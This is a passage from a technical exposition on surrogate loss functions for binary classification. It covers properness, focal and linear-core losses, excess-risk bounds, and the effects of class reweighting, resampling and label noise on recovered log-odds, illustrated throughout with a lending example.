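Zhang objects to this extra weight near 0 and 1. The best logistic score is 4.6 at η = 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and 13.8 at 0.999999, and it grows without limit as η approaches 1. A model must therefore output very large scores for near-certain cases and moderate ones elsewhere, and such a function can be hard to approximate. He traces the problem to the lowest conditional risk, whose slope becomes infinite at η = 0 and η = 1 for the logistic and exponential losses. For the squared loss, the slope is 4 at η = 0 and −4 at η = 1.

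The exponential loss has the same problem, but worse, because the expected loss grows exponentially with a wrong score instead of linearly. Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and a model overshoots to 0.99. The excess conditional risk is 1.27 under the exponential loss and 0.43 under the logistic loss. A score of 0, which implies a probability of 0.5, has an excess of about 0.2 under both. The squared loss reverses the order, with an excess of 0.14 for overshooting to 0.99 and 0.36 for a score of 0.

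Zhang's coin with a 0.999 chance of heads is an extreme case of this disagreement. The table gives the expected loss per toss for several stated probabilities of heads, using the Brier score as the squared loss.

| Stated probability of heads | Expected log loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 (true) | 0.0079 | 0.000999 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.001000 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0093 | 0.001000 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.809 |

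Under the squared loss, a stated probability of 1 scores as almost perfect and 0.1 as very poor, but under the log loss 0.1 scores better than 1. A single tails is enough for maximum likelihood to select 0.1, and there is an even chance of getting one within 693 tosses. Zhang therefore calls maximum likelihood "not a robust rare-event estimator".

The example depends on a predicted probability of exactly 1. Lowering it to 0.9999 reduces the expected log loss from infinity to 0.0093, far below the 2.30 for the model that predicts 0.1. A logistic model with a finite score never predicts exactly 1, and its score for this coin would have to exceed about 2,300 for its expected loss to be worse than 2.30. The example is therefore strong evidence against letting a model predict with certainty, but weaker evidence against the logistic loss as people normally use it. The need for large scores is the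 more practical objection.

Capping the log loss to avoid an infinite penalty makes it improper. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. With this floor, exaggerating lowers the expected loss: a forecaster who states that the coin always lands heads has an expected loss of 0.0069, while one who states the true probability of 0.999 has 0.0079. The squared loss is already bounded, so it needs no floor.

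Zhang's own proposal is a loss he calls the modified Huber loss:

- φ(v) = −4v if v is below −1;
- φ(v) = (1 − v)² if v is between −1 and 1;
- φ(v) = 0 if v is above 1.

The modified Huber loss has the same best score as the squared loss, 2η − 1, so scores between −1 and 1 are enough to give probabilities. Like the modified squared loss, it does not penalise a correct prediction for having a large margin. It also grows only linearly for badly wrong predictions, so at a margin of −5 it is 20, while the modified squared loss is 36. For an applicant with η = 0.99 and a score of 3, the excess conditional risk is 4.08 under the squared loss, 0.12 under the modified squared loss and 0.08 under the modified Huber loss.

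These three losses share a link but penalise departures from the best score differently. The link is therefore enough to interpret a score, but not to predict how well a model will do when it can't reach the best score everywhere.

### When a probability of zero is a grave error

A drawback of the modified Huber loss is that a model can easily predict a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For example, any score of 1 or more, such as 1.2, implies a probability of 1. The expected penalty for such a prediction is small if the true probability is close to the predicted one.

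*The problem with the Brier score* argues that such forecasts deserve a heavy penalty. It compares two constant forecasts of an uncommon event, one zero and the other low but positive. The Brier score favors the zero forecast, which the paper calls "a disaster" because the event sometimes happens. The paper attributes this to the Brier score's use of differences, whereas people judge small probabilities by ratios.

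*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that when the true probability is below 1/2, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast that is more than twice the true probability. For the lender's safest applicants, of whom 5 per cent default, it would rank a forecast of zero above a forecast of 11 per cent, although 11 per cent would be the safer mistake for a lender who sets interest rates.

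Updating by Bayes' theorem also leaves a probability of zero at zero, whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1, except to statements that are logically false or true.

Both losses are strictly proper, so the true probability minimizes the expected value of each. They differ only in how they rank wrong probabilities, and which ranking is better depends on the use. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. The earthquake paper likewise suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks in which overconfidence is less dangerous. Plain classification, which Zhang had in mind, is one such task.

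### The focal loss

The focal loss shows that a loss can fail to be proper without losing the class probability. Researchers in object detection introduced it in 2017 to concentrate training on hard examples. If a model gives probability q to the label that occurs, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ ln q,

where γ is a setting that the user chooses, often 2. With γ = 0 it is the ordinary log loss. With a larger γ, the factor (1 − q)^γ shrinks the loss on examples that the model already classifies confidently.

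*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the focal loss is consistent for classification for every γ, but strictly proper only when γ = 0. With two classes and γ above 0, the best output is closer to 1/2 than the true class probability η, except when η is 0, 1/2 or 1. For γ = 2, the best outputs for class probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 are 0.54, 0.63 and 0.85. A lender who read these outputs as probabilities would give a borrower with a 99 per cent chance of default a 15 per cent chance of repaying, instead of 1 per cent.

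The distortion is a fixed, increasing function of η, so it is possible to undo it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give the inverse in closed form. For two classes, let

h(q) = q/((1 − q)^γ − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) q ln q).

The true probability η is then h(q)/(h(q) + h(1 − q)), where q is the best output. This correction needs no further training and never changes the predicted class. The focal loss is therefore consistent for probability estimation by the definition used here, but it is not proper, because q determines η without being equal to it. No such correction exists for the hinge loss.

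Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, describe the same fact by decomposing the focal loss into a fixed map that raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. Training with the focal loss and then applying the map is equivalent to training with that proper loss. They also show that the map approximately multiplies the log-odds by a constant. For γ = 2, the constant is about 2.7 at all three probabilities above.

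In practice, the uncorrected outputs are sometimes better probability estimates. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image classifiers on two data sets and measured the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Under standard training, the correction narrowed the gap on SVHN, a large set of house-number images, but widened it on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images of everyday objects. Without the correction, the best γ on CIFAR-10 was 0 for a small network, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a very deep one. It rose to 3 when the deep network was trained on only a tenth of the data.

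This pattern fits both papers' explanation. Large networks trained on limited data tend to be overconfident on new cases, and the focal loss pushes them toward underconfidence, so the two errors can cancel, though they need not be equal in size. In further experiments, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the uncorrected focal loss did worse than the log loss on most of 30 data sets.

### New strictly proper losses

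A user can start from the weight function w and derive the matching loss and link, rather than choose an existing loss. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues do this in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks* (2026) for a problem where errors near 0 and 1 are especially harmful.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether payment reminders reduce defaults, but its staff chose which borrowers to remind. The lender can use inverse probability weighting, which estimates each borrower's probability of receiving a reminder and weights each reminded borrower by the inverse of that probability. A reminded borrower with a probability of 0.01 counts as 100 people. If the model estimates 0.005 instead, the same borrower counts as 200, and a few such cases can dominate the result.

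Plaud and colleagues derive an upper bound on the mean squared error of the estimated effect and calculate how sharply it rises when a probability is slightly wrong. Using this curvature as the weight gives

w(q) = 2/q² + 2/(1 − q)² + 2/q³ + 2/(1 − q)³.

The value of w is about 42,000 times as large at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5. For the log loss, the ratio is 25. Integrating w gives the matching link, and the best scores for probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99 are about 5.1, 30.9 and 10,197. With this link, the slope of the loss is the stated probability minus the label coded as 0 or 1, as for the logistic loss. With an ordinary sigmoid instead, the gradients would become extremely large near probabilities of 0 and 1.

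They compared the new loss with the log loss on 32 simulated settings built from real background data, with three ways of estimating the effect in each. The new loss gave a smaller error in 95 of the 96 comparisons when the model was a neural network, and in 62 of 96 when it used gradient boosting. The gains were larger when many of the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

This is the opposite of Zhang's advice, since the new loss needs much larger scores than the logistic loss and is far more sensitive near certainty. The sensitivity is useful here because the cost of an error grows that fast. However, the loss requires every true probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. For a borrower who did receive a reminder, the loss falls towards minus infinity as the stated probability approaches 1. In the population, the risk of a large loss from being wrong outweighs this reward. But on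 a finite sample, a model flexible enough to fit every label could lower its average loss without limit.

Another recent loss, from *Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026), is outside the margin framework. It divides the probability that a model gives to the correct label by the sum of the probabilities the model gives to that label across a batch of examples, then takes the negative logarithm. Each example's loss therefore depends on the predictions for the others, so we can no longer minimise the risk one input at a time.

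The loss is nevertheless provably strictly proper under a condition that, with two classes, requires η(x) to vary with x. The condition is needed because a model that gives every input the same probability has the same loss whatever that probability is. If every applicant had the same chance of default, minimizing the loss could not identify that chance.

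## How excess surrogate loss bounds excess error

The log-odds has the same sign as the Bayes classifier's choice, so a model that minimises the logistic risk exactly makes no avoidable errors. Training never reaches this minimiser because the data are finite, the model class may not contain it, and the optimiser stops early. This guarantee is therefore of little practical use unless something similar holds for models whose logistic risk is close to the minimum.

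A score can be close to the best one and still predict the wrong class. For applicants with a default probability of 0.51, the log-odds is 0.04. A score of −0.01 is only 0.05 away, and its conditional risk is only 0.0003 above the minimum, but it predicts repayment when default is more likely. This mistake raises the error rate for these applicants only from 0.49 to 0.51. For applicants with a default probability of 0.99, predicting repayment raises the error rate by 0.98, but any score that does so has a conditional risk at least 0.637 above the minimum. So if the excess surrogate risk is small, the model's mistakes must either be rare or barely raise the error rate. The bounds below make this precise by limiting the excess error, which is a model's error rate minus the Bayes error.

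### Zhang's bound

Zhang's Theorem 2.1 applies to any convex loss whose best score is positive when η is above 1/2. It compares the best score with a score of 0. Suppose that for some constants c > 0 and s ≥ 1, every η satisfies

|η − 1/2|^s ≤ c^s (C(η, 0) − C*(η)),

where C*(η) is again the lowest conditional risk. In words, the further η is from 1/2, the more a score of 0 must cost. Then every function f satisfies

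excess error ≤ 2c × (excess surrogate risk)^(1/s).

The first of the proof's three steps is to derive a formula for the excess error. Predicting the less likely class at an input raises the probability of error there from min(η, 1 − η) to max(η, 1 − η), a difference of |2η − 1|. Where the model predicts the more likely class, it does as well as the Bayes classifier. The excess error is therefore the population average of a quantity that equals |2η(x) − 1| where f(x) and 2η(x) − 1 disagree in sign and zero elsewhere.

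The second step uses convexity to show that a score of 0 is no worse than f at those inputs. Take η above 1/2, so that the best score is positive, and suppose f is negative. Then 0 lies between f and the best score. A convex function on an interval never exceeds the larger of its two endpoint values. The conditional risk is smallest at the best score, so its larger endpoint value is at f, and C(η, 0) ≤ C(η, f). The case of η below 1/2 is symmetric. The excess surrogate loss at every mistake is therefore at least C(η, 0) − C*(η).

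The last step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a non-negative quantity is at most the s-th root of the average of its s-th power. Half the excess error is the average of |η − 1/2| over the mistakes. By Jensen's inequality and the assumption, this is at most c times the s-th root of the average of C(η, 0) − C*(η) over the mistakes. By the second step, that average is at most the excess surrogate risk, which correctly classified inputs can only increase. Doubling both sides gives the theorem.

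### The bounds for individual losses

To apply the theorem, we need only the excess conditional risk of a score of 0. Let θ be |2η − 1|, which is how much predicting the less likely class at an input raises the error rate there, and let ε be the excess surrogate risk.

| Loss | Excess conditional risk of a score of 0 | c | s | Bound on excess error | Bound at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 1/2 | 1 | ε | 0.010 |
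| Squared | θ² | 1/2 | 2 | √ε | 0.100 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 1/√2 | 2 | √(2ε) | 0.141 |
| Logistic | ½(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) | 1/√2 | 2 | √(2ε) | 0.141 |

The modified squared and modified Huber losses have the same constants as the squared loss. For the logistic loss, the constant comes from the relative-entropy bound derived earlier, by which the excess logistic loss at a score of 0 is at least 2(η − 1/2)².

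In the lender's population, where the Bayes error is 0.145, an excess hinge loss of 0.01 guarantees an error rate of at most 0.155. The same excess under the logistic loss guarantees only an error rate of at most 0.286, which is worse than the 0.225 from predicting repayment for everyone. Halving the logistic bound on excess error requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value.

This does not mean that the hinge loss produces better classifiers, because an excess of 0.01 under one loss is not directly comparable to an excess of 0.01 under the other. One reason is the choice of units, since dividing the logistic loss by ln 2 turns an excess of 0.01 into 0.0144 without changing the model. The losses also have different minimizers. A model that outputs the exact log-odds for the lender's three groups has a logistic excess of zero but a hinge excess of 0.084. The best hinge scores,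 −1, −1 and 1, have a logistic excess of 0.087. Both models make the same decisions as the Bayes classifier. Which excess is easier to reduce depends on whether the model class can more easily approximate the log-odds or a function that jumps from −1 to 1.

### The ψ-transform

Zhang made no special effort to obtain the tightest bound. Bartlett and colleagues found it, and for any non-negative loss, convex or not. Their method starts from an input with class probability (1 + θ)/2 and asks how much surrogate loss a mistake there must cost. Let ψ̃(θ) be the lowest conditional risk that a zero or negative score can reach, minus the lowest that any score can reach. The ψ-transform of the loss, ψ, is the largest convex function that is nowhere above ψ̃. Taking a convex function makes Jensen's inequality available, and an argument like Zhang's then gives

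ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

No better bound of this form exists, because for every θ between 0 and 1, some population and model have an excess error of θ and an excess surrogate risk arbitrarily close to ψ(θ).

Bartlett and colleagues also use the transform to show when a bound is possible. They prove that ψ is positive for every θ above 0 exactly when the loss is consistent for classification. With a consistent loss, the error rate approaches the Bayes error in every population as the surrogate risk approaches its minimum, while any other loss fails to guarantee this in some population. Consistency is a condition on single inputs, so a condition of that kind is enough to control the error of models that only approach the minimum.

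For a convex loss that is consistent for classification, the calculation is short. The best score with the wrong sign is 0, and ψ̃ is already convex, so

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2).

These are the expressions in the second column of the table. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is ln 2 and C* is the binary entropy, so ψ(θ) is the gap between the entropy of a fair coin and that of a coin with bias (1 + θ)/2. For small θ it is

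ψ(θ) = θ²/2 + θ⁴/12 + …

The first term alone gives Zhang's bound of √(2ε), so its constant is the best possible when the excess is small. For example, if every applicant has a default probability of about 0.571, a model that scores them all just below 0 has a logistic excess of 0.01 and an excess error of 0.141. The exact bound is noticeably tighter than Zhang's only for large excesses. At an excess of 0.3, the exact bound is 0.733 and Zhang's is 0.775. Above 0.5, Zhang's bound is trivial because it exceeds 1, while the exact bound stays below 1 until the excess reaches ln 2.

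Bartlett and colleagues also show that a convex φ is consistent for classification if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and has a negative slope there. Under these conditions, as in Lin's argument, moving the score from 0 towards the more likely class lowers the risk.

A kink at 0 removes this incentive when η is near 1/2. In their example, φ(v) is e^(−2v) for margins up to 0 and e^(−v) for larger ones. Raising the score slightly above 0 lowers the loss on defaulters at rate 1 and raises the loss on repayers at rate 2, so it reduces the expected loss only if η exceeds 2/3. By symmetry, lowering the score helps only if η is below 1/3. For every applicant in between, the best score is 0, which gives no basis for a decision. The hinge loss also has a kink, but at a margin of 1, where it doesn't affect the sign of the best score.

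The kinked loss in this example is convex, decreasing and an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, yet it is not consistent for classification. So the upper-bound property, which textbooks use to defend surrogates, does not guarantee consistency. Conversely, every loss that is consistent for classification becomes an upper bound when multiplied by a suitable constant.

### Populations with few close calls

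The square root in the logistic bound comes from inputs where η is near 1/2. A wrong decision there adds θ to the error rate but only about θ²/2 to the surrogate loss, so the excess surrogate loss can be small even when many decisions are wrong. The bound improves if such inputs are rare.

In the extreme case, no input has a class probability within δ of 1/2. Then |η − 1/2| is at most (η − 1/2)²/δ everywhere, and the proof no longer needs Jensen's inequality. For this case, Zhang's Corollary 2.1 bounds the excess error by ε/δ, where ε is the excess logistic loss. In the lender's population, the group closest to the boundary has a default probability of 0.7, so δ is 0.2. An excess logistic loss of 0.01 then means an excess error of at most 0.05, down from 0.141.

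The guarantee is even stronger if the lender's inputs identify only an applicant's group, because the model must then give everyone in a group the same score. The mistake that raises the surrogate risk least is predicting repayment for the riskiest fifth of applicants, which adds at least 0.2 × 0.082 = 0.016. A model with a smaller excess surrogate risk therefore makes no avoidable errors.

Most populations have some inputs near the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues use a condition of Mammen and Tsybakov that limits their number: the probability that η(x) lies within t of 1/2, without being equal to it, is at most a constant times t^β. A larger β means fewer close calls. For losses whose ψ grows like θ², such as the logistic loss, the excess error is then at most a constant times

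ε^((1 + β)/(2 + β)).

The exponent comes from splitting the population at a distance t from the boundary. Each mistake within that distance adds at most 2t to the excess error, and the region has probability of order t^β, so these mistakes contribute at most order t^(1 + β). Mistakes farther away contribute at most ε/t, as in the extreme case. The two bounds are of the same order when t = ε^(1/(2 + β)), so the excess error is at most of order ε^((1 + β)/(2 + β)).

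When β = 0, the condition imposes no restriction and the bound is the usual square root. If η(x) has a bounded density around 1/2, then β = 1 and the exponent is 2/3. As β grows, the exponent approaches 1. Ignoring constants, an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001 bounds the excess error by 0.01 in the first case, about 0.002 in the second, and 0.0001 in the limit. The lender benefits without changing the training or knowing β. The hinge bound is already linear, so points with η(x) near 1/2 do not weaken it.

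### Must a smooth loss pay a square root?

The hinge loss has a linear bound, but its kink slows gradient methods. After T steps, the standard guarantees bound the excess surrogate risk by order 1/T for a smooth convex loss and 1/√T for one with kinks. Combining these with the bounds above gives an excess error of order 1/√T in both cases. The logistic loss trains faster, but the square root in its bound cancels this advantage. A smooth convex loss with a linear bound would reach order 1/T.

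Many researchers believed that no such loss could exist, according to *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025). One reason was a lower bound in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021). At η = 1/2, a score of 0 is optimal. If η moves to (1 + θ)/2 while the score stays just on the wrong side of 0, the excess error is θ. For a smooth, curved loss, the best score moves away from 0 by an amount proportional to θ. The surrogate excess grows with the square of the distance from the best score, so it is of order θ².

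Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, proved a matching result in both directions under weaker conditions. If φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0, then ψ(θ) lies between two positive multiples of θ² for small θ. The square root is then exactly the right rate. Their proof shows that the best score near the boundary is about θ|φ′(0)|/φ″(0), and a second-order expansion gives

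ψ(θ) ≈ θ² φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)).

For the logistic loss, φ′(0) = −1/2 and φ″(0) = 1/4, which gives θ²/2 as before. All the usual smooth losses meet the conditions, so we cannot use the rate to choose between them. Mao and colleagues look for differences in how the losses interact with a restricted model class, which a later section covers.

The formula also suggests a way out, since the coefficient grows without limit as the curvature φ″(0) shrinks. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, remove the curvature around 0 altogether. Their logistic version splits the logistic loss at 0, doubles it, and joins the halves with a straight line:

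- φ(v) = 2 + 2 ln(1 + e^(−1 − v)) if v is below −1;
- φ(v) = 1 + 2 ln 2 − v if v is between −1 and 1;
- φ(v) = 2 ln(1 + e^(1 − v)) if v is above 1.

The slope is −1 on both sides of each join, so the loss is convex and has a continuous derivative. As with the hinge loss, a classifier's excess error is at most its excess surrogate risk.

The linear bound does not contradict the 2024 theorem, because that theorem requires φ″(0) > 0 and here φ″(0) = 0. The second derivative of the logistic version jumps at margins of −1 and 1, but the linear bound does not depend on these jumps. Mohri and Zhong give another version that has the same bound and is twice continuously differentiable everywhere. The square root therefore results from curvature at the decision boundary rather than from smoothness alone.

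The straight segment shifts the best score away from zero by 1, so the best score is the log-odds plus 1 when η is above 1/2 and the log-odds minus 1 when η is below 1/2. An applicant with a default probability of 0.8 has a best score of 2.39 instead of the log-odds, 1.39. At η = 1/2, every score from −1 to 1 is equally good. The best score jumps from −1 to 1 as η passes 1/2, as it does for the hinge loss, but it still varies with η on either side. Subtracting the shift and applying the sigmoid recovers the probability, so this loss is consistent for probability estimation as well as for classification.

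This surrogate's lowest conditional risk is 2H(η) + 2 min(η, 1 − η), twice the sum of the binary entropy and the lowest possible error rate at that input. The corner in the second term at η = 1/2 makes the bound linear. Cao and colleagues had earlier worked in the opposite direction, adding the lowest achievable value of the target loss to an entropy-like function and deriving the surrogate from the sum. Their method gives a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear bound for any task with finitely many possible predictions and labels, along with a consistent estimator of the class probabilities. Mohri and Zhong note that, with two classes, the resulting surrogate belongs to their own family. With more classes, it generally has no explicit formula, and each gradient step requires solving an auxiliary problem.

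Mohri and Zhong checked the rates on a biased coin by calculating both excesses exactly for class probabilities between 0.5001 and 0.6. On logarithmic axes, the excess error rose with slope 1 against the linear-core excess and with slope 1/2 against the logistic excess. They then shortened the straight segment to run from −τ to τ. At τ = 0.00001, the curve was indistinguishable from the logistic one, because the transform for the logistic version is τθ plus twice the logistic ψ, or about τθ + θ². The linear term dominates only when θ is smaller than τ, and every θ in the test was larger than 0.00001.

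These calculations confirm the theorem, but they involve no training and do not show that training with the new loss gives a better classifier. For an applicant with η = 0.51 and a score just below 0, the logistic excess is 0.0002 and the linear-core excess is 0.0204, about a hundred times as large. A given excess therefore allows fewer such mistakes under the linear-core loss, but it may also be harder to reach.

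Results by Bartlett and colleagues suggest that, with finite data, a flatter loss can tighten the bound on excess error but slow estimation enough to cancel the gain. They studied the losses |v|^p − 2v plus a constant, which become flatter around 0 as p rises. The bound on excess error is proportional to ε^((p − 1)/p), where ε is the excess surrogate risk, so it is a square root at p = 2 and nearly linear for large p. But for linear models with ten inputs, their theory predicts that the excess surrogate risk over the best model in the class falls like 1/n at p = 2 and only like n^(−0.7) at p = 3.5, where n is the number of examples. Simulations with up to 10,000 examples matched these predictions very well at p = 2 and more roughly at p = 3.5. If the class contains the best function, multiplying the exponents gives an excess error of order 1/√n for both losses. When no inputs are close to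 the boundary, the bound is linear for both, so the more curved loss, p = 2, has the faster rate.

A linear-core loss is therefore easier to justify when the bottleneck is computation rather than data. Its clearest practical gains so far are computational. On a word-tagging task with 4,000 artificial tags, Mohri and Zhong reached a target accuracy about 17 times faster with such a loss than with a standard method, because its smoothness let them estimate gradients from a few sampled tags.

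### From the population to samples

All of these bounds take a small excess surrogate risk as given. Zhang splits this excess into two parts: the excess of the best function in the model class, and whatever training adds. His Theorem 4.1 shows that the first part is zero for any class probability η(x) if the model class is dense in the continuous functions, meaning that for every continuous function it contains one that is uniformly as close as desired.

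The functions in the class are continuous, but the best score may be infinite at some inputs and may jump between others. The proof first raises class probabilities below a small δ to δ and lowers those above 1 − δ to 1 − δ. This makes the best scores finite and barely changes the risk. By Lusin's theorem, some bounded continuous function equals these scores except on a set of inputs with very small probability. The class then contains a function close to that one. The argument requires that φ be lower at each positive margin than at the corresponding negative margin, that C* be continuous, and that the best score be finite and piecewise continuous for η strictly between 0 and 1. All five losses in the original comparison meet these conditions, as does the modified Huber loss.

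On bounded sets of inputs, neural networks with one hidden layer of unlimited width are dense in this sense if their activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. By Theorem 2.1, the error of such a network can then get arbitrarily close to the Bayes error if its surrogate risk gets close enough to the minimum. But these results only show that good weights exist, and with a class this rich, training on past loans alone can overfit.

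Theorem 4.4 adds the missing restraint for kernel methods, which build a score from measures of similarity between inputs. Training minimises

average loss on the n examples + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ measures how complicated f is and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the logistic loss, Zhang bounds the expected surrogate risk by the sum of two terms. One is the lowest value of the population risk plus the penalty. The other is 2M²/(λn), where M depends on the size of the inputs. The first term falls to the lowest possible risk as λ shrinks, provided the class is rich enough. The second limits how much any single example can influence the result, and it grows as λ shrinks.

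If λ tends to 0 while λn tends to infinity, for example with λ = 1/√n, the excess surrogate risk tends to 0 on average. By Theorem 2.1, the error rate then converges in probability to the Bayes error. This holds for every distribution with bounded inputs, given a suitable kernel such as the exponential of the inner product. The same condition on λ works for the hinge, squared, modified squared and modified Huber losses.

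The exponential loss needs a penalty that vanishes much more slowly, with λ(log n)² tending to infinity. The penalty allows scores of order 1/√λ, and at a badly wrong score of that size the slope of the exponential loss is of order e^(M√(2/λ)), so one misclassified example can greatly change the whole fitted function. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value. A penalty of λ = 1/√n therefore vanishes slowly enough for the logistic loss but not for the exponential loss, for which λ = 1/log n would be slow enough.

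Theorem 4.4 gives no rate that holds for every population, since the first term can fall arbitrarily slowly if η(x) is irregular. The second term can also be large at realistic sample sizes. With 10,000 loans, M = 1 and λ = 0.01, it is 0.02, and the logistic bound then allows an excess error of 0.2 from this term alone.

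## How reweighting, resampling and label noise change the recovered log-odds

The guarantees so far assume that past loans come from the population in which the lender will use the model, and that training counts every loan equally. Practitioners often break these assumptions deliberately, for example by giving a rare outcome more weight, and faulty records can also break them. The logistic loss then recovers the log-odds of the altered training data rather than those of the population.

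Here η̃ is the probability of a positive label at a given x in the altered data. In each case below, the new conditional risk is C(η̃, f) times a positive factor that does not depend on f, so the best score is ln(η̃/(1 − η̃)).

| Change to the training data | η̃ | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights w₊ and w₋ | w₊η/(w₊η + w₋(1 − η)) | log-odds + ln(w₊/w₋) |
| Sampling rates r₊ and r₋ | r₊η/(r₊η + r₋(1 − η)) | log-odds + ln(r₊/r₋) |
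| Random label flips at rate ρ | (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ | same sign, closer to 0 |
| Smoothed targets 1 − ρ and ρ | (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ | same sign, closer to 0 |

### Class weights and sampling rates

Suppose the lender multiplies the loss on each defaulter by w₊ and the loss on each repayer by w₋. The conditional risk becomes

w₊η ln(1 + e^(−f)) + w₋(1 − η) ln(1 + e^f).

Dividing by w₊η + w₋(1 − η) makes the two coefficients sum to 1, so they are η̃ and 1 − η̃. The odds η̃/(1 − η̃) are w₊/w₋ times the true odds, so the weighting adds ln(w₊/w₋) to the best score. For example, if η = 0.1, the true odds of default are 1 to 9. Weighting defaulters nine times as heavily makes the odds even, so the model's predicted probability is 0.5.

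*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) applies this step to an arbitrary loss. The best score is always the one the loss assigns to the reweighted probability η̃, but reweighting does not always shift the best score by a constant. Under the squared loss, a ninefold weight on the positive class raises the best score by 0.8 at η = 0.1 and by only 0.18 at η = 0.9.

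Sampling the classes at different rates has the same effect. If the lender keeps each defaulter with probability r₊ and each repayer with probability r₋, the score rises by ln(r₊/r₋). Subtracting this number before applying the sigmoid restores η. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data. In simulations and on data from the International Stroke Trial, the uncorrected models were very poorly calibrated, and the corrected ones were generally better calibrated.

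The correction is the same for every applicant if the chance of keeping a loan in the data depends only on its outcome. If that chance also depends on x, the shift is ln(r₊(x)/r₋(x)), which can differ between applicants. Many lenders know outcomes only for the loans they approved. This causes no shift if they approved loans using x alone, because r₊(x) and r₋(x) are then equal. But if loan officers also screened out bad risks using interviews whose findings aren't recorded in x, the model will understate the risk of new applicants.

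### The score as a density ratio

Bayes' theorem explains why the shift is the same at every x. Let π be the fraction of positives, and let p₊ and p₋ be the densities of x among positives and negatives. Then

ln(η(x)/(1 − η(x))) = ln(p₊(x)/p₋(x)) + ln(π/(1 − π)).

The log-odds are the log ratio of the two class densities plus the log ratio of the class proportions. Class weights and sampling rates change only the second term. When the classes are equally large after weighting and sampling, that term is zero and the score is the log density ratio.

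The class label can also record which of two distributions a point was drawn from. If we label equally large samples from any two distributions +1 and −1 and train a classifier on them, its best score under the logistic loss is the log of the first density divided by the second. We don't have to estimate either density separately. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means 1 and 0, the score is x − 1/2. Making the first sample ten times as large adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the score.

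### Wrong labels and smoothed labels

Now suppose the lender's records give the wrong outcome for a random fraction ρ of loans, whatever their x and true outcome. A recorded default is either a true default, with probability (1 − ρ)η, or a misrecorded repayment, with probability ρ(1 − η). Adding these gives η̃ = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ, and therefore

η̃ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η − 1/2).

If ρ is below 1/2, noise moves every probability towards 1/2 but never across it. The best score therefore keeps its sign, and an unrestricted model still gives the Bayes classifier. With a restricted model class, however, label noise can make convex methods classify very poorly.

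The log-odds shrink most where the labels are nearly certain. With ρ = 0.1, a class probability of 0.99 becomes 0.892, and its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 2.11. At η = 0.6, the log-odds fall only from 0.41 to 0.32. The best score at this noise rate cannot exceed ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. A lender who knows ρ can recover the true probability as (η̃ − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

Reid and Williamson work out which decisions change at thresholds other than 1/2. For a threshold c below 1/2, noise wrongly moves an applicant over the threshold if η is at least (c − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) but below c. With a 10 per cent limit and ρ = 0.02, the lender wrongly rejects applicants with default probabilities between 0.083 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, η̃ is never below 0.1, so the lender rejects even the safest applicants.

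Unequal error rates can also change the sign of the recovered log-odds. Suppose the records miss 30 per cent of defaults and contain no other errors. Then η̃ = 0.7η, so the lender's riskiest group, with a default probability of 0.7, appears to have a probability of 0.49, and the model predicts repayment. A lender who knows the error rate can correct this with class weights. A true probability of 1/2 corresponds to η̃ = 0.35, so weighting recorded defaults by 0.65 and recorded repayments by 0.35 makes the score change sign there. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses weighted surrogates of this kind, which tractable methods such as support vector machines can minimise.

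Label smoothing makes the same change deliberately. It replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 1 − ρ and ρ, so the loss on a defaulter becomes

(1 − ρ) ln(1 + e^(−f)) + ρ ln(1 + e^f).

This is the expected loss after a random flip, so the best score is the same as under label noise. With targets of 0.95 and 0.05, no best score is larger than ln 19, or 2.94, in absolute value. The cap also applies to the training sample, where a fully flexible model with one past loan at each x gives scores of ±2.94 instead of ±∞. These targets bias the estimated probabilities in a known way, so the safest applicants get a default probability of 0.095 instead of 0.05 unless the lender inverts the formula.

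### Evidence from medical risk prediction

Medical researchers often balance their training data when a disease is rare. Random undersampling drops examples from the larger class, and random oversampling repeats examples from the smaller one. SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new examples by interpolating between an example in the smaller class and one of its nearest neighbours in that class. If a fraction π of patients have the disease, balancing the classes by random sampling should raise every patient's log-odds by ln((1 − π)/π).

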